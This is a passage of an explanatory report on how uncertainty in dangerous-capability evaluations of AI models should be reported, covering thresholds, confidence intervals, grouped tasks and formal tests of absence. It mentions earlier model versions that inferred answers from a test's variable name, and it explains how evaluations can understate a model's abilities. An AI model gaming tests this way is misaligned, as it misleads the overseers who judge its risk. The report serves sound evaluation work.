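# Reporting uncertainty when dangerous-capability tests of AI meet a risk threshold

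## How a test score comes to trigger safeguards

Companies that build large AI models test them for abilities that could lead to mass harm, mainly help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Many of these companies have published a safety policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, counted twelve developers with such a policy. When a new model is ready, its developer runs the tests and announces whether the model has crossed a threshold, usually in a system card, the report released with the model. The announcement is often only a sentence or two long. The test results behind it contain several kinds of error, many of which the developer can measure and publish.

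On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, the higher of the two levels in its policy. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

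To judge that verdict, a reader needs to know how many systems "many" means, how good their defenses were, how many OpenAI tried, and how often the model failed. The reader also needs to know what tools and how much computing power the model had, and whether a slightly worse result would have changed the verdict. Any answers are in the steps that lead from a concern about real-world harm to a decision about a product.

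### From a threat to a decision

The process starts with a threat model, an account of who could do what harm with the model, and how. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses three catastrophic scenarios for cyberattacks: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions. The attacker may be a malicious user or the model itself, acting without anyone's permission.

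Next, the developer writes down the ability that would make such scenarios realistic. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and a hardened system is one with strong defenses switched on. The second is that it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets when told only the goal. Neither condition includes a number, and OpenAI leaves the people who apply the definition to interpret "many", "hardened" and "critical".

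Developers can't check such a definition by having a model attack a real bank, so they build proxy tests, which are safe tasks that require similar skills. Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, has 22 challenges in isolated environments, where the model must break into software to recover a hidden flag. Proxy tests in biology resemble the real danger less closely. In one, the model predicts which variants of the shell of AAV, a virus commonly used as a carrier in gene therapy, will package successfully.

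For some tests, the developer also sets an indicator threshold, a score it treats as a sign that the model may have crossed the capability threshold. TroubleshootingBench contains 156 questions about faults in laboratory procedures. Its indicator threshold is 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among twelve experts with PhDs, and Astra scored 48.4%. The AAV test belongs to a higher capability threshold. Its indicator threshold is a correlation of 0.600 between predictions and measurements, and Astra reached 0.528.

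People then have to decide whether the scores meet the threshold. Astra solved 10 of 22 challenges on Sandbox Bench, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved one, but no formula converts 10 of 22 into "many hardened systems". OpenAI's security experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both. Irregular, an outside security lab, ran separate tests and observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI published both findings and concluded that Astra meets the threshold. That may well be right, but it depends on a judgment about what counts as hardened, which readers cannot recompute from the scores.

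A developer can also declare a threshold met based on judgment instead of a test score. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic declared its threshold for AI research met because of what it expected from future models rather than anything it had observed in current ones.

The verdict can be that a capability is ruled in, ruled out, or not ruled out. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. On September 1, after more tests, it ruled that capability in (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

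Safeguards are the last step in the process, but in this case some began before the final decision about the capability. In August, when OpenAI had neither confirmed nor ruled out the capability, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. The September release added stronger refusals of harmful requests, real-time monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, and limits on access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

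### How three developers word their thresholds

OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical, across all its risk areas. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical one could open "unprecedented new pathways". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model at High, and while a model at Critical is still in development. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, recommends which safeguards to require. The definitions may soon change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the framework was being prepared. OpenAI still used the Critical definition quoted above to reach the September verdict on Astra.

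Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026) has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. The lower weapons threshold covers systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and use them, if the weapons have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic also tests for cyber ability and restricts it, but that ability, which put Astra at OpenAI's highest level, is not by itself a capability threshold at Anthropic.

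The research threshold comes closest to a measurable quantity. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, and looks likely to speed up further. The company still revised the wording in April and July, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

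More broadly, Anthropic also concedes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The first version of its policy, from 2023, prescribed tests and a safety margin, which was a sixfold scaling buffer between the model under test and the threshold. Anthropic dropped both in October 2024. It argued that its best tests changed too quickly to prescribe and that the science of evaluation was too immature to say how large the buffer should be. Anthropic has also loosened its requirements for models that cross a threshold. For future levels of ability, it no longer lists fixed controls and instead asks for a strong argument that the model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely.

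Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets thresholds called critical capability levels, which the company defines generally as the levels at which frontier AI models would pose severe risks without further safeguards. The tests serve as early warnings. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes a wider assessment, in which staff analyze the model's capabilities as a whole and explicitly decide whether the risk is acceptable. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the latest changes but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Much of what OpenAI and Anthropic do also relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

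### Missed crossings and false alarms

The developer can wrongly conclude that the model lacks an ability, which is a missed crossing, or wrongly conclude that the model has it, which is a false alarm.

If a developer fails to detect that a model has crossed a risk threshold, the harm falls mainly on outsiders. If OpenAI had wrongly cleared Astra, it would have exposed people who depend on the power grids, factories and banks in OpenAI's threat model. Most of them have no part in the decision, and many have never used the product. The developer's reputation would also suffer and it might face legal action, but it would bear only a small share of the harm from a catastrophe.

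A false alarm burdens the developer and its legitimate customers. The Astra verdict gives a rough idea of that burden, since safeguards have the same effects whether or not the verdict behind them is correct. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, and Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also warned users that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people who defend computer systems. In June, Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively. They triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and some of the requests they caught were harmless. Two months later, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

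(Developers call a blocked harmless request a "false positive". That is an error of the filter about a request, and it happens with models that really are dangerous. A false alarm is an error about the model.)

Anthropic argues that caution can also harm the public. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep going, but that doesn't make it wrong. It implies that declaring every model dangerous could do harm through false alarms.

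A false alarm hurts the developer within weeks by delaying revenue and annoying customers. But if the developer fails to detect that a model has crossed the threshold, it may not find out until somebody exploits the dangerous capability. Outsiders therefore have good reason to ask how sure the developer was of its conclusion.

### What 10 out of 22 can tell a reader

Developers sometimes admit doubt. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but said it held this view "with some uncertainty". Statistics can quantify one part of this uncertainty.

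Astra solved 10 of the 22 challenges on Sandbox Bench, a score of 45.5%. It might have solved eight or twelve if OpenAI had written 22 other challenges of the same kind. The score is only an estimate of what matters, the share of all such challenges that Astra would solve. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of cases if researchers repeated the whole study many times. The 95% is not the probability that any one range contains the true value. Wilson's formula, a common method for proportions, gives a range of about 27% to 65% here.

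The calculation also treats the 22 challenges as a random draw from a larger pool. But OpenAI chose them to resemble its own internal systems, so the uncertainty about other software is probably greater than calculated.

Ruling a capability out depends on the upper bound, the highest true value that still fits the data at a stated confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol solved one of the 22 challenges, or 4.5%. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of at most one success in 22 independent attempts is $(1-p)^{22} + 22p(1-p)^{21}$. This chance is 5% when $p$ is about 0.20, and lower if $p$ is higher. The upper bound at 95% confidence is therefore roughly 20%, more than four times the score. If OpenAI had set an indicator threshold of 15% on this test, Sol's upper bound would exceed it even though its score is well below it.

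### Errors that shrink and errors that stay

The interval for Astra covers only sampling error, which arises because a test contains just some of the possible tasks. Three other sources of uncertainty matter when judging whether a model meets a threshold.

Results vary from run to run. On Irregular's test of long attack sequences, Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59%, so it often failed challenges that it solved on other attempts.

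Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, computing budget and training to bring out a model's ability. If it is incomplete, a test may understate that ability. Anthropic reported in 2024 that some of its earlier evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers. Refusals have a similar effect, because a model that declines to answer doesn't show what it knows. Astra's score on TroubleshootingBench rises from 48.4% to 63.5% when OpenAI adjusts for refusals.

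A proxy test may measure a dangerous capability only indirectly, so its result can be too high or too low. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspects that memory inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and broke in using a different published flaw that it recalled.

Sampling error and run-to-run variance are random, so they are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, and both shrink with enough of the right kind of data. If Astra had solved 100 of 220 challenges, the same 45.5%, Wilson's interval would run from 39% to 52%, about a third as wide as before. But repeating each of the 22 challenges a thousand times would nearly eliminate the run-to-run variance without reducing the sampling error, because there would still be only 22 challenges.

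Incomplete elicitation and differences between the test and the real danger produce systematic error, which pushes results in one direction no matter how much data the developer collects. If the systematic error is $b$ and the random error has variance $\sigma^2/n$ with $n$ tasks, the expected squared error is $b^2 + \sigma^2/n$, and adding tasks shrinks only the second term. For example, if refusals lower a test's score by 15 percentage points, about the gap on TroubleshootingBench, to a measured rate near 45%, the typical total error is about 18 points with 22 tasks and still 15 with 2,200.

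The larger test is worse in one respect, because its 95% interval would look precise but almost certainly exclude the true value. The interval would extend only about two points to either side of an estimate that is 15 points too low.

To find systematic error, a developer generally has to measure the same ability under different conditions rather than add tasks. OpenAI knows how refusals affect the TroubleshootingBench score because it computed the score both ways. It is harder to measure how much a proxy task differs from the dangerous one. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model ranks how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells through the receptor proteins of various mammals, using laboratory results on existing spike proteins. Astra scored 0.42. Designing a new pathogen is a different and harder task, and OpenAI relied on its own discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts to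 decide what score on the test would be worrying for it, provisionally choosing 0.75.

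## What a small set of tasks can show

The upper bound of about 20% for GPT-5.6 Sol came from raising the assumed success rate until a result as low as one success in 22 tasks became implausible. C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published the general form of this method in 1934. The method treats the tasks as independent draws, each with the same unknown chance $p$ of success, and gives an interval for any score.

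Suppose a model succeeds on $x$ of $n$ tasks. The 95% interval runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, which solve

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^{k}(1-p_L)^{n-k}=0.025 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^{k}(1-p_U)^{n-k}=0.025.$$

A model whose true rate is $p_L$ would score this high or higher only 2.5% of the time, and one whose true rate is $p_U$ would score this low or lower equally rarely. For Astra's 10 of 22 on Sandbox Bench, the Clopper-Pearson interval is about 24% to 68%, slightly wider than Wilson's 27% to 65%. Statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson interval exact because it uses the binomial probabilities themselves, which Wilson's formula only approximates. It covers the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, and usually more often, so it tends to be wide.

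### When a model fails every task

To rule a capability out, a developer can put the whole 5% at the upper end. If the model fails every task, the sum has a single term, the chance of $n$ failures in a row:

$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_U = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

(For a quick estimate, $3/n$ is close enough once $n$ is above 20 or so.)

After ten failures in ten tasks, the bound on the model's success rate is 26%. A model that succeeds on one task in four would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of failing all ten. To claim a rate below 5%, the developer needs 59 straight failures, and to claim a rate below 1%, it needs 299. The number of tasks therefore limits how low a rate the developer can claim. Even if a model had failed all 22 challenges on Sandbox Bench, the bound would have been 13%, so no result on that test could rule out a 10% success rate. The same calculation applies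 in toxicology when none of a small group of animals falls ill.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, reported a Google DeepMind test in which the model solved none of the 12 hardest challenges. Its true success rate on challenges of that kind could still be as high as 22%.

The formula also gives a lower bound on the success rate when a model gets a perfect score. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the model succeeded in 12 of 12 simulated attacks. A model with a true success rate below $0.05^{1/12}$, about 78%, would do that less than 5% of the time, so 78% is the one-sided 95% lower bound. This assumes 12 separate attacks, since 12 attempts at one scenario would give a bound for that scenario alone.

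Some claims need no interval, such as the claim that Astra can break into a hardened browser, because it has done so. But the Critical threshold requires "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's experts tried two. Astra broke into both, which would give a lower bound of 22% for the share of similar systems it could break into if the two had been chosen at random, but they weren't.

### Error bars for large tests and for small ones

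Most published error bars in AI evaluation come from a simpler formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set it out for developers, along with a way of thinking about what it measures. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger unseen pool. If $\bar{s}$ is the share of $n$ questions that the model answers correctly, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the pool's true average, is

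$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n},$$

and the 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The justification is the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Miller asks developers to print the standard error and the number of questions beside every score.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, replied that the tests that now matter most rarely have many tasks. Expert-written tasks cost a lot, so specialized tests often have only tens of them. The formula can fail badly on sets this small. If a model fails all ten tasks in a set, $\bar{s}$ and the standard error are both zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point and wrongly implies certainty that the model can never succeed.

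GPT-5.6 Sol's result on Sandbox Bench, one success in 22, comes close to this. Miller's formula gives an interval from −4% to 13%. The impossible negative values are harmless, but the upper end is a more serious problem because the exact interval reaches 23%. Under the last section's imaginary indicator threshold of 15%, a developer using Miller's formula would report that the whole interval lies below the threshold, even though the exact interval extends well above it.

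Bowyer and colleagues measured how often the intervals fail in general by simulating tests with known success rates. They drew 100 success rates at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 data sets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and repeated the whole process five times. The normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate too rarely at every size, and only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. Bootstrapping, which resamples the observed results to estimate their spread, also did poorly. Wilson's interval did well, as did a Bayesian interval based on the starting assumption that all success rates are equally likely.

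After a run of $n$ failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound of the Bayesian interval is $1-0.05^{1/(n+1)}$, which is the exact formula with one extra failure added. For ten failures it gives 24% instead of 26%. People who accept the starting assumption can also say that the true rate lies below 24% with 95% probability, which is the statement they usually want to make.

Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their paper's title suggests. They agree that the normal approximation works when its assumptions hold, and Miller had larger tests in mind. In one of Miller's examples, a developer needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models. The approximation can also work on small sets. For Astra's result of 10 out of 22, it gives a range of 25% to 66%, very close to the exact answer. It becomes unreliable near 0% and 100%, which is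 where developers rule capabilities out or in.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's interval to the exact one, which they consider too conservative. Their preference seems right for comparing products, but Wilson's interval would be a poor choice for ruling out a dangerous capability. Their simulations average over all success rates from 0 to 1, and an interval can do well on average while failing at the low rates that matter here. If a model fails all ten tasks, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound on its success rate is 21%. Yet a model with a true rate of 22% would fail all ten tasks 8% of the time, so the developer would wrongly exclude the true rate more often than the intended 5%. The exact bound never exceeds that error rate, but it leaves some harmless models in the "not ruled out" category for longer.

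### The pool behind the tasks

All these intervals describe the pool of unseen tasks. A threshold verdict also applies to that pool, because an attacker will choose targets that were not in the test.

Developers build the tasks that their staff can think of, run safely and grade, rather than drawing them at random from everything an attacker might try. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, a theoretical paper from 2024, shows how this can distort an estimate. In the paper, evaluators infer a lower bound on a model's ability from the dangers their tests detect. In one scenario, the detection rate drops to 0.1 above a certain level of ability, perhaps because nobody had the resources to write harder tests. As the simulated model improves past that level, the estimate falls further behind its actual ability.

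*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, examines when a limited set of tests can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks. For a family spread over several environments, the number of tests needed depends on a statistical distance called the χ²-radius. A developer seldom knows how different the untested environments are, so it usually can't calculate that number. It can at least state which family of tasks it means. For Sandbox Bench, an honest description would be "challenges like these, in systems built like ours", which is much narrower than "hardened real-world critical systems".

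### Tasks that come in groups

Even within the chosen pool, tasks often share a source. A developer may write several questions about one laboratory procedure, or take ten flaws from one piece of software. A model that answers one question about the procedure correctly will tend to answer the others correctly too, so the later questions add less information than the first.

Miller adapts a standard correction from the social sciences. For every pair of questions in the same group, the correction multiplies the two scores' distances from the average. It then sums these products, divides the sum by $n^2$, and adds the result to the squared standard error. When a model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected standard error was 1.34 points, about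 three times the uncorrected 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction raised the standard error by only about 10%.

A simpler formula helps with planning. If each group has $m$ tasks and the correlation between results in the same group is $\rho$, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho.$$

At $\rho=0$ the groups don't matter. At $\rho=1$ the developer has only as many independent observations as it has groups.

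Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how drawing problems from fewer templates affects scores on GSM-Symbolic, a test that creates many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems were instead ten versions from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals stayed about as wide as before, so they contained the true score only about half the time. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software tasks from 12 code repositories. Results within a repository were barely correlated, and drawing 40 tasks from just two repositories raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

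The correction can change whether a threshold falls inside the interval around a score. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, three for each of 52 laboratory protocols. Astra scored 48.4% against an indicator threshold of 36.4%. If the questions are independent, the interval is about 41% to 56%, which is above the threshold. If Astra always gets all three questions on a protocol right or all three wrong, the interval widens to 35% to 62%, which includes the threshold. With the correlation of 0.74 that Qiu estimated for mathematics templates, the lower end is 36.1%, just below the threshold. The true correlation may well be lower, and Astra's refusal-adjusted score of 63.5% clears the threshold in every case. But the number of questions alone doesn't show how much evidence the unadjusted score provides.

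Sometimes evaluators discover the groups only after the test. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, with 50 categories of crash and five attempts at each, for a total of 250 trials. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that almost every success used the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from. The trials therefore provide a lot of evidence about those two bugs and much less about how many flaws in Firefox the model could exploit. Anthropic rightly ran the test again without the two bugs, and counted four distinct bugs that the model could use.

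A score of zero can also result from the way a model answers. OpenAI gave Astra sets of five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target protein. Only one in each set did. The data covered 492 binding sites on 43 target proteins, and OpenAI reports a score of 0.0%. If each site counts as one task, the upper bound is 0.6% if the sites are independent and 6.7% if only the target proteins are. Both are far below the indicator threshold of 30%. But Astra's score probably reflects the way it answered, since a model that always named one candidate at random would be right 20% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. OpenAI has since retired the test, mainly because some earlier versions of the model had worked out from a variable's name that each set contained a single binder.

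Messing (2026) found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, according to the summary in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The correct standard errors would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. The free Python library *evalci* (2026) makes this easy to fix by computing clustered standard errors, but it requires the result of every task, not just a published total.

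Miller's correction becomes unreliable with very few groups, because so few give little information about how much groups differ. Qiu tried the closest equivalent, resampling whole repositories. With 40 tasks from two repositories, the intervals covered the true score 53% of the time, and with a single repository they never did. Estimating the correlation from other systems' results on the same test worked much better. Ten earlier submissions to SWE-bench Verified were enough to predict the extra spread for a typical new one to within about 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. Developers could do this easily because they already run their older models on the same tests. The method was less reliable for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

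### A formal test of absence

A developer that wants to claim a capability is absent can test that claim with a method designed for the purpose. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out how in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They observe that current evaluations readily produce evidence that a model can do something, but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it can't do it at a rate relevant to policy.

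Their test begins with a safety threshold $p_0$, the success rate that would be worrying. The starting assumption is that the model's true rate is at least $p_0$. The developer may reject this assumption, and call the capability absent, only if the observed number of successes $k$ would be sufficiently unlikely at $p_0$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_0^{i}(1-p_0)^{n-i}\le 0.05.$$

This amounts to checking whether the one-sided exact upper bound is at or below $p_0$. Because the test starts by assuming danger, a tiny study leaves that assumption in place. In the usual significance test, which starts by assuming there is no effect, a tiny study finds none and seems to settle the matter.

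The table gives the smallest number of tasks that can exclude a given rate at 95% confidence, depending on how many times the model succeeds.

| Rate to exclude | No successes | One success | Two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A test that allows no successes will often fail to clear a model whose true success rate is below the worrying rate. Suppose the worrying rate is 5% and the model's true rate is 1%. The model will fail all of 59 tasks only 55% of the time, so the test's power, the probability that it clears a model that should be cleared, is 55%. With 124 tasks and up to two successes allowed, the power rises to 87%. In both designs, the risk of wrongly clearing a model whose true rate is 5% is at most one in twenty.

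Many dangerous-capability tasks take hours of computing and expert grading, so Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a test that can stop early. A developer can't simply repeat the ordinary test after each task and stop at the first favorable result, because each repetition adds another chance of error. The sequential probability ratio test avoids this by tracking how likely the results so far are at one possible success rate compared with another. With rates of 1% and 5%, as before, each failure by the model is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, times as likely at 1% as at 5%, and each success is a fifth as likely. The developer multiplies these factors together as results arrive and can clear the model when the product reaches 20. If the model's true success rate is 5%, the product has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20.

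In this example, testing can stop after 73 straight failures, whereas the plan with 124 tasks needs at least 122. Each success adds about 39 to the number of failures needed, so the saving shrinks if the model sometimes succeeds. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the saving at up to 40% of trials on average when the capability is absent. A full design also needs a rule for giving up, or testing a capable model could go on indefinitely.

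Developers usually test for several capabilities, which raises the chance that at least one verdict is wrong. Suppose ten capabilities are all exactly at their thresholds and the developer gives each a separate 5% test. If the tests are independent, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of capabilities, so each test here has to meet a 0.5% standard. Ruling out a 5% success rate then takes 104 straight failures instead of 59.

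Simes's correction is less strict. For each of the ten capabilities, the developer calculates a p-value, the chance of a result at least as low as the one observed if the true rate equals the threshold. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.10/10, and so on. If any p-value is at or below its limit, the developer can conclude that at least one capability is below the threshold, but it needs a further step to identify which.

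Whether a developer needs to correct for running multiple tests depends on the claim. If it announces only that all ten capabilities are absent, and does so only when every test rules out its capability, ordinary 5% tests suffice. That announcement is wrong only if a capability is present and its own test missed it, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. But developers issue separate verdicts for biology, cyberattacks and AI research, and adjust the safeguards for each. Any single wrong clearance then matters, so the correction is appropriate.

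Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and concluded that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings had too little power for the policy claims attached to them. This is easy to believe, since the zero successes in 12 tasks that Rodriguez and colleagues reported could not have excluded a 10% success rate, which takes 29 tasks. But the judgment depends on $p_0$, and developers' definitions seldom contain such a number, so critics have to infer it from the wording. A developer could reply that critics chose the wrong rate, but would have to state the right one to be convincing.

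### The interval around Anthropic's capability index

Anthropic also tracks a capability index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. It uses the index to judge whether AI progress is speeding up, which bears on its threshold for automated research. The index uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, to place models and benchmarks on a common scale, so a model's score depends on how it does on benchmarks of varying difficulty. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives the model 162.1 points, with a 95% interval of 158.0 to 167.3, based on 40 benchmarks. Claude Mythos 5 has 161.3 points, with an interval of 157.3 to 165.4, based on 67 benchmarks.

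To get the intervals, Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results. Its earlier card for Mythos Preview describes the same procedure. Neither card mentions rescaling the intervals, and without rescaling they are probably too narrow.

The reason is clearest for a plain average. Let the scores on $n$ benchmarks have variance $\sigma^2$. The standard error of their average, as an estimate for the pool of possible benchmarks, is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Now draw $m$ of the $n$ benchmarks without replacement and average those. Across repeated draws, the variance of the result is

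$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right).$$

With $m=0.8n$ this equals $0.25\,\sigma^2/n$, so the standard deviation across draws is half the true standard error. It is too small because the draws overlap. Two random selections of 32 benchmarks from the same 40 typically share about 26, so they differ less than two fresh sets would. Statisticians correct for the overlap by doubling the standard deviation, or avoid the problem by drawing 40 benchmarks with replacement.

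If the index behaved like an average, the corrected interval for Opus 5 would be about 154 to 173. This is only a rough guide, because benchmarks near a model's level affect its score more than ones that are far too easy for it. Anthropic noted in the Mythos Preview card that few benchmarks were hard enough to place that model precisely. Each refit also changes the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks and the positions of other models. Related benchmarks would widen the interval further, for the same reason that related questions do. With only 100 refits, each end of the interval depends on the two or three most extreme results. Anthropic could determine the size of the error by simulating models of known ability and checking how often its intervals contain the right value.

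Anthropic's statement that Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are statistically indistinguishable would still hold with a wider interval, but it would be less informative, because imprecise measurement alone can make two models indistinguishable. Miller recommends comparing two models by taking the difference between their scores on each shared question, which largely cancels out the questions' difficulty. In one of Miller's examples, this cuts the variance by a third. Anthropic could similarly subtract one model's index from the other's in every refit and report an interval for the difference, again corrected for the overlap.

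Wider intervals also make the index weaker evidence about acceleration. Opus 5 is above the earlier trend line. Anthropic does not interpret this as a further change in slope but says the picture is inconclusive, and it relies more on its staff's experience that the model can't replace its researchers. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had divided the trend's recent slope by its earlier slope and found a ratio between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it split the two periods. That range includes the doubling in Anthropic's policy, but the company attributed the faster progress to human research, based largely on interviews with the people involved. That explanation can't be tested by putting an interval around the index.

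## Variation between runs and the choice of the best score

The intervals for Sandbox Bench treat each challenge as either solved or failed. If Astra attempted the same 22 challenges again, it would probably solve some it had failed and fail some it had solved, so its score of 10 is partly luck.

Much of this luck arises because a language model gives each possible next word (or piece of a word) a probability, and the software then draws one at random. In a task with hundreds of steps, one different word near the start can lead the model to use a different tool and then follow a different plan. Evaluators can set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely word. Results still vary, according to *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries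 and the EU. One cause is that the company running the model processes requests in batches, which can slightly change the arithmetic.

Tools add more variation because a command can hang or a connection can drop partway through a run. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench on Claude Opus 5, it limited each tool call to 30 minutes and gave each attempt 12 hours instead of the usual 5, so that slow thinking would not end an attempt early.

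Graders are another source of variation, especially when a second language model does the marking, because it may give the same answer different marks on different occasions. ExploitBench avoids this by having programs check each stage of an attack. Anthropic tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past gene-synthesis companies' screening. The company says that the test's grading protocol makes some of the criteria variable, and it is not confident that differences between models on this test carry over to the real world.

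### How much extra runs help

Let $p_i$ be the model's true success rate on task $i$, the share of attempts that would succeed if it kept trying forever. The between-task variance $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much these rates differ from one task to another. The within-task variance $\sigma_w^2$ measures how far a single run scatters around its own task's rate. For pass-or-fail tasks it is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. With $n$ independently chosen tasks and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the mean score is

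$$\text{Var}(\text{mean})=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nK}.$$

Extra runs shrink only the second term.

An invented evaluation has 24 tasks, 5 runs of each and a mean score of 0.60. The between-task variance is 0.15 and the within-task variance is 0.09. For pass-or-fail results, the two must add up to the mean times one minus the mean, which here is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. The variance of the mean is 0.15/24 + 0.09/120 = 0.0070, which gives a standard error of 0.084. The table shows the standard error for other designs with the same two variances.

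| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 24 | 0.100 |
| 24 | 5 | 120 | 0.084 |
| 24 | 50 | 1,200 | 0.080 |
| 48 | 5 | 240 | 0.059 |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 0.045 |

Increasing the runs per task from 5 to 50 multiplies the computing cost by ten but lowers the standard error by only 0.004. Spreading the original 120 runs over 120 different tasks would nearly halve the standard error, but a new task usually costs much more than another run of an existing one.

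A developer would also get the figure in the last row if it mistakenly treated the 120 runs on 24 tasks as 120 independent results. This is the grouping error from the previous section, with each task's five runs forming a group. To avoid it, the developer can average the five runs on each task, take the standard deviation of the 24 averages, and divide by $\sqrt{24}$. That gives 0.084 without estimating the two variances separately.

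Only the second term matters when a developer wants to know whether a new version of the model does better than the old one on these same 24 tasks, because the choice of tasks affects both versions. The run-to-run part of the standard error is $\sqrt{0.09/120}$, or 0.027, for each version. With one run per task it would be 0.061, so the extra runs are well worth doing here.

### One success or every success

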